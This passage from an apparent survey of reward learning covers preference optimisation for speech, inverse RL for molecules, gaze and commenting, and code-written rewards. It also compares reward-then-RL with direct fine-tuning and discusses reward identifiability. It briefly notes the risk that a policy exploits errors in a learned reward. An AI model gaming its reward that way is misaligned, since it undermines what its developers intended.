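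*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested whether training a model to prefer recordings improves its speech. The researchers trained CosyVoice, a 300-million-parameter model, using DPO and two objectives, APO-zero and NCA, that treat the preferred and rejected outputs separately. In some runs, the preferred speech came from Qwen3-TTS, a stronger model, instead of recordings. The table gives the percentage of words wrong on two test sets, and the average change in log-probability per token for the preferred speech and for the original model's own speech.

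| Training | Errors, LibriTTS | Errors, SEED | Preferred speech | Model's own speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 4.27 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO, recordings | 4.59 | 6.33 | −0.35 | −1.45 |
| APO-zero, recordings | 3.73 | 3.70 | +0.08 | −0.52 |
| NCA, recordings | 3.76 | 3.74 | +0.03 | −0.42 |
| DPO, Qwen3-TTS speech | 3.27 | 2.60 | −0.32 | −1.40 |

DPO made the recordings less probable. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so the loss can fall while the recordings and the model's own speech both become less probable, as long as the log probability of the model's speech falls more. With $\beta$ at 0.01 instead of 0.1, DPO's error rate on LibriTTS rose to 29.8%, while the rates for APO-zero and NCA stayed below 3.8%.

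The changes in log-probability are also implicit rewards, because each is a log ratio against the starting model. Among the models trained on recordings, DPO's reward separates recordings from the model's own speech by 1.10 per token, compared with 0.60 for APO-zero and 0.45 for NCA. The DPO model had the largest separation but also the most errors, which is a good reason to judge such a reward by the speech its model produces.

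A fall in the probability of the demonstrations isn't always harmful. When DPO used Qwen3-TTS speech as the preferred examples, the probability of that speech fell almost as much, but errors also fell. The quality of the demonstrations may explain the difference. CosyVoice must convert speech into its own tokens before learning from it, and this conversion removed most of the recordings' advantage in intelligibility, while the Qwen3-TTS speech kept its advantage. Even before conversion, an automatic predictor of perceived quality rated the recordings below CosyVoice's own speech (4.07 against 4.36).

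Real speech can also be a poor target for reasons unrelated to sound. *Align-SLM* (2024) trained a model to continue spoken passages, and listeners found its continuations more meaningful than the original ones from the audiobook. The originals may have relied on parts of the book the listeners had not heard.

Vu and colleagues also tried to make the transition to recordings more gradual by first training the model on targets that began with a recording and ended with the model's own speech. This reduced DPO's error rate on LibriTTS from 4.59% to 4.26%, which was still worse than no training. They used only automatic measures. The gains from APO-zero and NCA on LibriTTS are small enough to be due to chance. On a second speech model, GPT-SoVITS, training directly on recordings with APO-zero or NCA did not reduce errors on LibriTTS, and training with DPO nearly doubled them.

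### Proposing new molecules

SMILES notation represents a molecule as a string of characters, such as "CCO" for ethanol, so a language model can generate molecules one character at a time. In *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Structural Evolution of Small Molecules*, Agyemang, Addo and colleagues (2020) first trained a network on about 1.5 million drug-like compounds to teach it the notation. They then inferred a reward from 7,732 compounds that a classifier had predicted to be active against the dopamine D2 receptor, a target of many psychiatric drugs.

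Their method is maximum-entropy IRL, with the normalising constant estimated from the policy's own samples:

$$Z=\sum_y e^{r(y)}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\pi(y)}\right].$$

Dividing by $\pi(y)$ corrects for the policy generating some molecules more often than others. If it generates one molecule ten times as often as another with the same reward, each sample of the more common one counts a tenth as much. RL moves the policy towards molecules with high rewards, which contribute most to the sum, so the estimate of $Z$ should improve during training.

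Agyemang and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from each trained generator and used a separate model to predict the samples' activity. The threshold for "active" in the table is the average predicted activity of the demonstrations. Drug-likeness is scored from 0 to 1.

| | Distinct valid molecules | Active | Share active | Drug-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 6,927 | 1,715 | 25% | 0.61 |
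| RL with the inferred reward | 3,264 | 2,406 | 74% | 0.27 |
| RL with the activity model as reward | 4,538 | 3,465 | 76% | 0.24 |

Using the inferred reward tripled the share of active molecules compared with fine-tuning, but produced only 1.4 times as many of them, because two thirds of the samples were invalid or duplicates. The fine-tuning results are also suspicious, because the paper reports exactly 6,927 distinct molecules after fine-tuning in all four experiments, with identical scores on every general property, although each experiment had its own demonstrations. Fine-tuning evidently did not adapt the generator to any of them, so the comparison doesn't show how well fine-tuning would work if done properly.

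The fall in drug-likeness shows that the generator did not match its demonstrations, which averaged 0.60 on this measure. It also exceeded them on activity, where only 64% of the demonstrations passed the threshold. If maximum-entropy IRL had converged with a reward sensitive to both properties, the generated molecules would have matched the demonstrations on both. But Agyemang and colleagues stopped training when predicted activity reached its target and kept the version with the best activity score, so the procedure did nothing to preserve drug-likeness.

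The researchers tested the reward more directly on JAK2, an enzyme that some drugs inhibit. They learned a reward from molecules designed to inhibit JAK2 strongly, reversed its sign, and used it to generate weak inhibitors. Of the distinct molecules, 20% met the target, compared with 6% for the pretrained generator and 14% for an earlier RL method with a hand-designed reward (although that method produced more of them in total, 1,078 against 693). The learned reward therefore probably captured something about potency, beyond what the demonstrations looked like.

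All these activities are predicted, and the researchers did not make any of the molecules. Because a classifier chose the dopamine demonstrations, the inferred reward may partly reconstruct that classifier, which the researchers could have used directly as a reward. The method would be more useful if laboratory tests had identified the active compounds and no reliable predictor existed.

### Where people look for an object

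Predicted gaze can help a reward model judge text, and a reward function can also be learned from eye movements themselves. In *Predicting Goal-directed Human Attention Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) recorded ten people searching for 18 kinds of object in 6,202 photographs. The recordings contain about 300,000 fixations, which are pauses of the eyes on one place. Their model learned from photographs that contained the target.

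People see sharply only near the point they are looking at. The state therefore consists of maps that show where an image-recognition network believes each of 134 kinds of object and background to be. At first, the maps come from a blurred copy of the photograph. After each fixation, the model updates them by

$$B_{t+1}=M_t\odot H+(1-M_t)\odot B_t,$$

where $B_t$ is the current set of maps, $H$ is the set made from the sharp photograph, and $M_t$ is 1 near the fixation and 0 elsewhere. The action is the next place to look. A critic learns to distinguish human fixations from the policy's, and the logarithm of its output is the reward.

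The table compares this method with behaviour cloning, which used the same states and policy network, and with a detector that looks wherever the target seems most likely to be. Efficiency is the straight-line distance to the target divided by the distance the eyes travelled. Similarity measures how closely a model's sequence of fixations matches a person's.

| | Efficiency | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
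| People | 0.862 | 0.490 |
| Inverse RL | 0.826 | 0.422 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.706 | 0.409 |
| Object detector | 0.687 | 0.414 |

The similarity score for people shows how well one person's fixations predict another's on the same photograph. Inverse RL found targets almost as efficiently as people did, but it closed only about a sixth of the similarity gap between behaviour cloning and people. Similarity is the more relevant measure for explaining where people look, since a model can find the target quickly by a different route. When the model was trained on nine viewers, it predicted the tenth viewer's eye movements about as well as a model trained on that viewer's own data.

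Yang and colleagues also mapped the learned reward. In one photograph, a laptop had a high reward when the target was a computer mouse, as did a monitor when the target was a television. In a street scene, the stop sign had almost no reward during a search for a car. *Predicting Goal-directed Attention Control Using Inverse-Reinforcement Learning* (Zelinsky, Chen and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of searches for clocks and microwaves, produced reward maps suggesting that people look along walls for clocks.

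These maps are plausible, but they may not show what a viewer finds rewarding. *Predicting Visual Attention and Distraction During Visual Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the critic rewards human-like behaviour. A bright spot therefore marks a place where, by the critic's estimate, a person is more likely to look than the current policy is. If the policy imitated people perfectly, the ideal critic's map would be uniform, even though people would still be looking for the mouse near the laptop.

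Yang and colleagues got closer to an explanation by deleting one kind of object from the model's beliefs and measuring how its search changed. Pavement helped the model find cars, but trucks distracted it. Cakes helped it find knives, but forks distracted it. These results show which objects the policy relies on, but finding out whether people rely on the same ones would require editing the photographs and recording where people look.

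### Why people comment on videos

Most IRL methods assume that some reward explains the behaviour. Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019) tested that assumption in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*. For each of 18 video categories, such as news or gaming, they treated the viewers as a single decision-maker. The state is whether a video has more than 10,000 views one day after publication. The action, measured a day later, combines the number of comments (under 100, or at least 100) with the balance of likes and dislikes (negative, neutral or positive), giving six possible actions.

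Their model assumes that attention is costly, so viewers act on an imperfect impression of a video's popularity. The behaviour fits the model if some utility $u(x,a)$, the economists' term for a reward, meets two conditions. Whenever the group takes action $a$, no other action $b$ would have been better on average:

$$\sum_x p(x\mid a)\,\big[u(x,a)-u(x,b)\big]\ge 0.$$

Swapping the ways of paying attention between categories must also not raise the total utility. Hoiles and colleagues tested this on 153 pairs of categories, and 45 passed. Those 45 are all the pairs among ten of the categories, which contain 90% of the videos.

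Passing this test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a utility that is the same for every state and action meets both conditions, just as a zero reward fits any behaviour on Ng and Russell's grid. A pair can therefore fail only if the computation excludes such utilities. When the researchers dropped the cost of attention, all 18 categories passed. With the cost included, the pairs that failed did so narrowly. Hoiles and colleagues interpret this as a sign that commenting in every category is approximately rational, but it could also mean that the test is easy to pass.

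Prediction is a better test of an explanation. The researchers estimated utilities from 80% of the videos and predicted the group's action at high and low view counts in nine categories. They compared each prediction with the action most indicative of that view count in the remaining videos. The paper reports 83% accuracy, counting a prediction as correct if it is within two places on the six-point scale of actions. A prediction of few comments and negative ratings therefore counts as correct even when the ratings were positive. Only five of the 18 predictions were exactly right.

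The utilities correctly predicted whether there would be many or few comments in 15 of the 18 cases. The rule "many views, many comments" would have been right in 16, so the utilities did not improve on it here.

Hoiles and colleagues conclude that users prefer to comment on popular videos, but popular videos would attract more comments even without such a preference because more people see them. The paper also fits a curve to the data, in which a video with $v$ views gets about $0.023\,v^{0.88}$ comments. According to this curve, a single view is less likely to lead to a comment on a popular video. A video with 10,000 views gets 7.6 comments per thousand views, while one with a million gets 4.4 per thousand.

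The researchers suggest that a platform could use the estimated utilities to improve its recommendations. The test would then be whether users are more satisfied with what they see. A utility inferred from comments could fail this test even if it predicted comments perfectly, because people also comment on videos that annoy them.

### Rewards written as code

All these rewards are hard to inspect, except for the table of YouTube utilities. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the reward as a Python program, which people can read. The method works as follows:

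1. The language model reads expert demonstrations and writes a set of candidate programs.
2. Each program gets a fitness score for how well it separates expert states from others, using the critic formula that Finn and colleagues proposed.
3. The language model revises the fitter programs after seeing their code and examples that they scored badly, and the best versions survive.
4. If necessary, RL trains an agent on the best program, and the agent's attempts become new negative examples.

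The tests cover simple grid-world games, simulated robots and tasks in a phone's clock app. In a test that combined many games, agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the true reward and 31% for generative adversarial imitation learning. GRACE used eight demonstrations per game and the adversarial method used 2,000. However, GRACE's programs read exact codes for every object in the game, while the adversarial critic had to recognise the objects in images, so the comparison favours GRACE.

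Readable code makes some errors easy to find. In a game where the agent must open two doors in a certain order, GRACE often wrote a reward that ignored the order. In another, where the agent must put two balls in the correct rooms, GRACE sometimes rewarded it for dropping them anywhere. The researchers report that adding a suitable negative example fixes such errors. The program for setting a phone timer gives full reward once the right digits are on the screen, even if the timer hasn't started. This is fine if the user only wants the time entered, but not if they expect an alarm.

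The language model's code comments can mislead. In the printed reward for a one-legged hopping robot, a comment describes one line as a "bonus for negative feature 0", but the line subtracts points when feature 0 is negative. Another line subtracts points when feature 0 is positive, so together they reward the robot for keeping it near zero. GRACE's rewards still trained this robot almost as well as the true reward did, so the robot's good performance would not have revealed the mistake.

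Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that code is poorly suited to judging raw images or sound, because it is hard to write a program that recognises a cat from its pixels. They suggest letting the programs call pretrained recognition networks. The overall logic would remain readable, but a neural network would again judge what is in the picture.

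## When learning a reward first beats training on the data directly

Fitting a reward and then running RL often produces better models than training directly on the data, even though direct training should do at least as well. The learned reward contains no information about what people want beyond what was in its training data, and sampling from the policy adds none because that same reward scores the samples. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved when the two methods must give the same result and ran experiments to find out why they often don't.

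### When the two routes must agree

Suppose the data are preference pairs, and the reward model can express exactly what the policy can. For every policy $\pi$ in the class there is a reward $\log\pi(y\mid x)$, and there are no other rewards. Direct training puts log-probabilities into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and maximises it over policies. Reward learning maximises the same likelihood over rewards. Both search the same functions with the same objective, so the best reward is $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that direct training finds. RL with an entropy bonus then maximises

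$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)\big]+\mathcal{H}(\pi)=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi),$$

which is highest at $\pi=\hat\pi$. RL has only recovered the policy that direct training had already found. With log ratios as rewards and a KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus, the same cancellation gives the DPO policy. For demonstrations, the three-answer example had the same outcome: an unrestricted reward reproduced each answer's share of the data.

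The result holds for any amount of data, but it requires exact optimisation in both stages. The version with a reference model also requires the best policies to lie within the policy class. If many rewards fit the data equally well, the theorem guarantees only that the two methods have the same set of solutions. Neural networks can usually fit a finite dataset in many ways, so learning a reward first and training a policy directly may lead to different solutions.

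### The same data and optimiser, but different results

Swamy and colleagues tested the equivalence on summaries of online posts, using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from the same human comparisons. The reward model differed only by one extra layer that outputs a score. For the direct route, they trained the policy by applying DPO to the human pairs. For the two-stage route, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model and applied DPO to the best and worst.

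GPT-4o chose the two-stage summaries more often, and the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 points as the researchers reduced the amount of preference data. Both methods used the same number of training steps, so extra training could not explain the gap. The two-stage method also improved a model already trained directly on the data, without any new human data. The regularised likelihood improved too, so the gain did not rest only on GPT-4o's judgments.

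Other experiments tested particular explanations:

- **Extra prompts.** A reward model can score answers to prompts for which nobody has compared any. Adding prompts from the fine-tuning dataset, which had written summaries but no comparisons, nearly tripled the training set but barely improved the win rate. They came from the same collection of posts, though, so the test says little about prompts on new subjects.
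- **Wider data.** Reward models might make better use of comparisons between many different models' outputs. The two-stage method still improved the directly trained policy when all the comparisons came from one model.
- **Staying close to the reference.** Direct training may control drift less well, but both routes used the same regulariser and the gap remained.
- **Better judgement on unfamiliar answers.** The separate reward model was better than log-probabilities at choosing among new samples. It was also better on held-out pairs from the original dataset, so the advantage did not begin with unfamiliar answers.

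### Is judging easier to learn than producing?

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an output is often simpler than producing one, a difference known as the generation–verification gap. In a maze, a reward only has to record the goal and the walls, while a policy has to record the right direction in every square. If training tends to find simple functions, it may need fewer examples to find a good reward than a good policy, even when both networks are the same size. RL then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward. Swamy and colleagues proved that, if RL finds the best policy exactly, the result is the maximum-likelihood policy within that smaller set.

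Two experiments tested this explanation by removing the gap between how hard a summary is to write and how hard it is to judge. When the task was to write two-word summaries, which are almost as hard to judge as to write, the two-stage method gained only about one percentage point. In the other experiment, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Here the two-stage method gave no improvement, although another round of direct training gave a small one.

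Both results fit the explanation, but they also fit others. A two-word summary leaves little room for an early mistake to affect later words. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the human summary for a new post, so it may have learned a poor reward. Much smaller reward models also chose among summaries about as well as ones the size of the policy, which supports the idea that summaries are simple to judge, at least at the level these models reached.

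Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of this account. They proved that a model doesn't have to produce good answers for its log ratio to recognise them, so such a requirement can't explain why a log ratio usually scores new answers less accurately than a separate reward model. A log ratio can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct answers rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For example, if the reference model finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts and $\delta=\beta\log 2$, a model that finds one twice in a billion attempts can still rank every correct answer above every incorrect one.

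They confirmed this on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Solutions are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model did not generate a single valid route, but on new networks its log ratio picked the valid route from a pair 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the log ratio's dependence on particular tokens. Raising the probability of one answer may not raise that of a paraphrase, and can even lower it. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole text, which may be similar for both answers. In their experiments, separate reward models did better when the answers were paraphrased or translated, but log ratios did as well or better when the subject changed from general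 chat to mathematics or code. The advantage of a separate reward model therefore seems to depend partly on how it represents text, and should matter most when a good answer can be worded in many ways.

### When a question has many correct answers

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a theoretical case for learning what counts as correct when the only data are demonstrations. A mathematics problem may have millions of acceptable solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation. Maximum likelihood training is meant to reproduce how often the expert writes each one, although a user needs only one.

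Suppose a task has one of two possible rules, either that any number is correct or that only even numbers are. Every demonstration is even, so both rules fit. If we train by maximum likelihood over all policies that always follow at least one of these rules, the resulting policy can repeat the demonstrated answers on the training questions but give odd numbers on new ones, because the likelihood doesn't constrain its answers there. A learner that compares the rules can choose an even number, which is correct under both.

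Joshi and colleagues proved that likelihood training can fail in this way when the set of possible rewards is small but the expert chooses arbitrarily among correct answers. They designed a different learner that falls short of an optimal expert by an amount of order $\log|\mathcal{R}|/m$, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of possible rewards and $m$ is the number of demonstrations. This bound does not depend on how many answers are possible or correct. Likelihood training has a similar guarantee if the expert's policy itself belongs to a small known class.

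The theory shows that a reward can be easier to learn than the expert's behavior, but it doesn't cover the usual procedure of fitting a neural reward and running RL. For a reward network with $N$ parameters stored in 32 bits each, $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ can be as large as $32N$ bits, so the bound is useful only if the effective number of rewards is much smaller than $2^{32N}$.

### What the model's own samples contribute

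Training a model on its own samples might also teach it to correct its mistakes. But in ordinary text generation, a model has few ways to return to a demonstrated state, which may be why such samples added little accuracy in the experiments with value-based fine-tuning. Training on samples can also make a good but rare kind of answer more common.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a string of +1s and −1s whose product the model has to find. Some training examples give only the final product, which is very hard to learn. Others also show the running product after each number, which makes every step easy. If a share $p$ of the examples have these long solutions, the trained model writes a long, correct solution with probability $p$ and otherwise guesses, so its samples are right with probability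 $(1+p)/2$, or 62.5% when $p=0.25$.

A model that always takes the most likely next token did no better than guessing when $p$ was below 1/3. A short guess matches the first token of a long solution half the time, so after that token the odds of continuing rather than stopping are $p$ to $(1-p)/2$. Continuing is therefore more likely only if $p$ exceeds 1/3. Training on more than 12 million sequences did not solve the problem for strings of 50 numbers.

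RL solved it quickly. Suppose each round keeps only correct samples and retrains the model on them. All the long solutions are correct, but only half of the short guesses are, so the odds of a long solution double each round. If long solutions start at 25% of samples, they reach 40% after one round, which is enough to pass the threshold. If they start at 1%, six rounds are enough. Tsilivis and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a simplified model, provided long solutions are not exponentially rare. In the transformer experiments, RL could fail if it began before the model had learned the long solutions well enough.

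The likelihood-trained model correctly matched the proportions in its data, but different proportions would have produced more right answers. These experiments used an exact check as the reward, so they show that selecting among a model's own samples helps, but not that a reward learned from the same demonstrations would select equally well.

### Spreading and concentrating probability

The two routes can also differ because they use opposite directions of the KL divergence. Maximum likelihood minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, where $p$ is the data distribution. RL on the fitted reward minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$, where $\pi_r$ is the best unrestricted policy for that reward.

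Suppose half the experts write both the opening and the body of an answer formally, and the other half write both casually. A limited policy has to choose the style of each part independently. Maximum likelihood makes each part formal half the time, because the penalty for leaving out either kind of expert answer is infinite. Half the policy's answers then mix the two styles, which no expert does. If a more flexible reward model has learned the experts' distribution, RL puts the infinite penalty on mixed answers instead. The policy then writes every answer in the same style, either formal or casual, and loses half the variety.

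The difference matters most when the policy cannot represent the data exactly, as when a small model imitates a stronger writer or a fast image generator imitates real photographs. The experiments on learning to steer an image generator showed a similar trade-off between variety and realism. Swamy and colleagues did not isolate this effect in their tests on summaries.

### Generalisation to changed tasks

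In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model under one set of rules and tested it under another. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, training used directions such as "north" and the test used directions such as "left". The table gives the percentage success rates under the new rules, counted per step for navigation.

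| | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Fine-tuning made the model worse on every changed task, while RL improved it. The fall to 1.3% may partly reflect answers given in the old format, since a model that continues to write "north" will fail even if it has worked out the correct route. RL also had information that the demonstrations lacked, because a verifier checked each attempt and gave feedback. Chu and colleagues still had to fine-tune the model before RL to make its output format stable.

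Later work found that fine-tuning does much better with different training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that, with suitable examples, ordinary fine-tuning can match or exceed RL. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training data to narrow the gap in vision-language models. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that comparisons often give RL far more examples. In their set-up, RL learned from eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while fine-tuning had one correct answer.

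One study trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. RL raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on about 15,000 solutions raised it less. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct solutions, the same number as in the RL run, came close to RL. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions, to match the total number in the RL run, produced a score equal to RL's. The incorrect solutions may have helped because many of their intermediate steps were sound. Larger datasets also contained more examples of rarely used solution methods, and the models fine-tuned on them used those methods more often on the new tasks.

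Fine-tuning on the best dataset led to better generalisation than RL, but 90% of that dataset's solutions came from a model that had already been through RL. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can pass on what a model learned through RL, but it doesn't show that ordinary demonstrations would have been enough. Some of the models fine-tuned on the smaller datasets scored about 1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing would give about 10%, probably because many of their answers were in a form that the scoring program could not read.

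### Forgetting

Training a model on a new task can damage its existing abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. At similar performance on the new task, RL preserved the old abilities much better than fine-tuning did, even without a KL penalty.

RL tends to stay near the starting model because it reinforces answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Keeping only its correct samples changes the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. This is the fully correct policy closest to the original, with a KL divergence of 0.92. Imitating a demonstrator who always gives the rarer correct answer would instead lead to a divergence of 2.30.

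In a small image-classification task with several acceptable labels, the trained model's divergence from the starting model on the new task predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96. For language models, the $R^2$ was 0.71. The best predictor was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the trained model. The theory about staying close to the starting model concerns the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, which predicted forgetting nearly as well in the small task. The theory doesn't explain why either divergence should damage old abilities.

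Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the effects of using the model's own samples and using incorrect examples separately. On science questions, training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full RL. Adding incorrect answers to training on a fixed dataset did not help. On the small task, fine-tuning on labels that were both correct and as close as possible to the starting model caused even less forgetting than RL.

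A reward learned from demonstrations may not prevent forgetting. If the reward makes the policy match the demonstrator exactly, the policy ends up as far from the starting model as successful fine-tuning would take it. To reduce forgetting, the reward has to be high for good answers that the starting model already tends to give, or a KL penalty has to keep the policy from fully matching the demonstrator.

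### Reweighting tokens instead of learning a reward

Fine-tuning itself can also change to behave more like RL. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, write its gradient for a demonstration $y^*$ as an average over the model's own samples:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

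The gradient of supervised fine-tuning can be written as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for copying the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise, divided by the probability of the answer. One argument for changing these weights is that the division gives unlikely answers too much weight and leads to overfitting. But the policy samples unlikely answers correspondingly rarely, and the two factors cancel in the average, so the case for changing the weights has to rest on experiments rather than on the equation alone.

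Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token, and treats this weight as a constant when computing the gradient. Ordinary fine-tuning raises a demonstrated token's logit with a gradient of size 0.99 if the token's probability is 0.01, and 0.1 if its probability is 0.9. DFT changes these sizes to about 0.01 and 0.09, so the unlikely token goes from having about ten times the likely token's influence to having about a ninth of it.

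Since $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$, DFT in effect maximises the sum of the demonstrated tokens' probabilities instead of their log-probabilities. It therefore favours always giving the experts' most common answer, as the plain-probability reward for reasoning does.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 mathematics solutions. The table gives their average accuracy on five benchmarks in per cent.

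| | Starting model | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

DFT's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was largest for the two models that started out strongest, which makes sense for a method that relies on the model's existing probabilities. The test also suited DFT because it averaged results over 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 1. A model that concentrates its probability makes fewer random errors at that setting, so sampling from the ordinary fine-tuned model at a lower temperature might have narrowed the gap.

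A token may have a low probability because it is wrong, because other tokens would do as well, or because it contains something the model hasn't learned. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that DFT and similar methods all give demonstrated tokens weights of zero or more, which can weaken or strengthen the pull towards a token but cannot reverse it.

Their alternative, SCALE, begins with ordinary fine-tuning and then freezes the result. If a layer originally computed $Wh$ from an input $h$, and fine-tuning added $\Delta W h$, SCALE computes

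$$Wh+\lambda\,\Delta W h .$$

A small gate sets $\lambda$ for each token and layer. A value of 1 keeps the change from fine-tuning, 0 removes it, a negative value reverses it, and a value above 1 amplifies it. The gates learn to make the model's next-token predictions less uncertain.

SCALE averaged 37.8%, 43.6% and 36.6% in mathematics on three Qwen models, between 1.9 and 6.1 points above DFT. But in Li and colleagues' own two-answer analysis, reducing uncertainty helps when the model already favours the correct answer and hurts when it favours the wrong one. Neither method makes good use of demonstrations that contradict a confident mistake, although the model could learn the most from them.

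### What the extra stage costs

Ordinary fine-tuning updates one network on a fixed dataset. DFT uses almost the same resources, and SCALE adds only a short second stage with few trainable parameters. DPO also needs probabilities from a reference model. Wang and colleagues note that PPO involves four models: usually the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a network that estimates values.

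Sampling often takes the larger share of compute. The two-stage method of Swamy and colleagues generated 25 summaries for every prompt. Fine-tuning can also require sampling if another model has to write the data. Hou and colleagues allowed up to 128 attempts to find one correct solution to each problem, though later training runs could reuse the solutions. A critic that keeps learning, like RARO's, also has to evaluate new samples throughout training.

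RL is also easier to destabilise than fine-tuning. In the number-string experiments, one algorithm became unstable when sampling at a high temperature with a reward for only the final answer. A learned reward adds the risk that the policy will exploit errors in the reward, whereas fine-tuning trains on answers that somebody chose to include.

### When to use each route

Direct fine-tuning is better when there are many good demonstrations, the model can represent them, and their full variety is worth keeping. It is also better for teaching facts or formats that the model almost never produces by itself, since RL cannot reinforce an answer that never appears among its samples. If a stronger model or an earlier RL run has produced varied solutions, fine-tuning on them can take less compute than another RL run and generalise equally well.

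Token reweighting suits cases where the model already knows the subject, the demonstrations contain many arbitrary or doubtful word choices, and one good answer matters more than variety. It is a poor choice if the unlikely tokens contain the information the model is supposed to learn.

Learning a reward is worth the extra stage when outputs are long, many different answers are acceptable, and it is simpler to describe what makes an answer acceptable than how to write one. The starting model must already produce some good answers, and the reward must distinguish them from bad ones. RARO's results on mathematics, where it beat fine-tuning on the experts' final answers, fit these conditions. An available verifier usually makes a learned reward unnecessary for correctness, although one can still help with style or give partial credit. Direct training is the sensible first choice when the output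 is short or when judging it requires knowing the exact answer.

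## What the data leave undetermined, and what optimisation does to the errors

A learned reward can fit its training data perfectly and still be wrong, because many different rewards fit the same data. In the three-answer example, adding 5 to each fitted reward changes 0.34, −0.41 and −0.69 to 5.34, 4.59 and 4.31 but leaves the policy at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. More demonstrations would not help us choose between the two sets of rewards, because both predict the same demonstrations.

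This ambiguity is harmless in training, because training depends only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Other ambiguities can be harmful, and RL can turn a small error in the reward into a large error in the policy's outputs.

### Dividing a reward among tokens

Scoring every token adds more freedom, because the reward shaping described earlier leaves the best policy unchanged. If a function $\Phi$ gives a number to each partial text and zero to a finished one, the shaped reward for a token $a$ that turns the text $s$ into $s'$ is

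$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Suppose that after the prompt "The color of the sky" the answer "is blue" is worth 1 in total and "is green" is worth 0. Here are three ways to divide those totals when $\gamma=1$ and $\Phi(\text{prompt})=0$.

| | "is" | "blue" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reward on the last token | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $\Phi=1$ after "is" | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $\Phi=-4$ after "is" | −4 | 5 | 4 |

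In the last row, the wrong word earns 4 points and the harmless "is" loses 4. For text, every way of dividing fixed total rewards among tokens is a form of reward shaping, because only one sequence of tokens produces each partial text. A method that reports token rewards therefore needs an extra assumption, such as a penalty on large rewards.

### What each kind of data can settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain possible even after unlimited data of various kinds. The table applies its main results to text, assuming that people behave exactly as the learning method supposes.

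| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Only the best answers | Everything except which answers are best |
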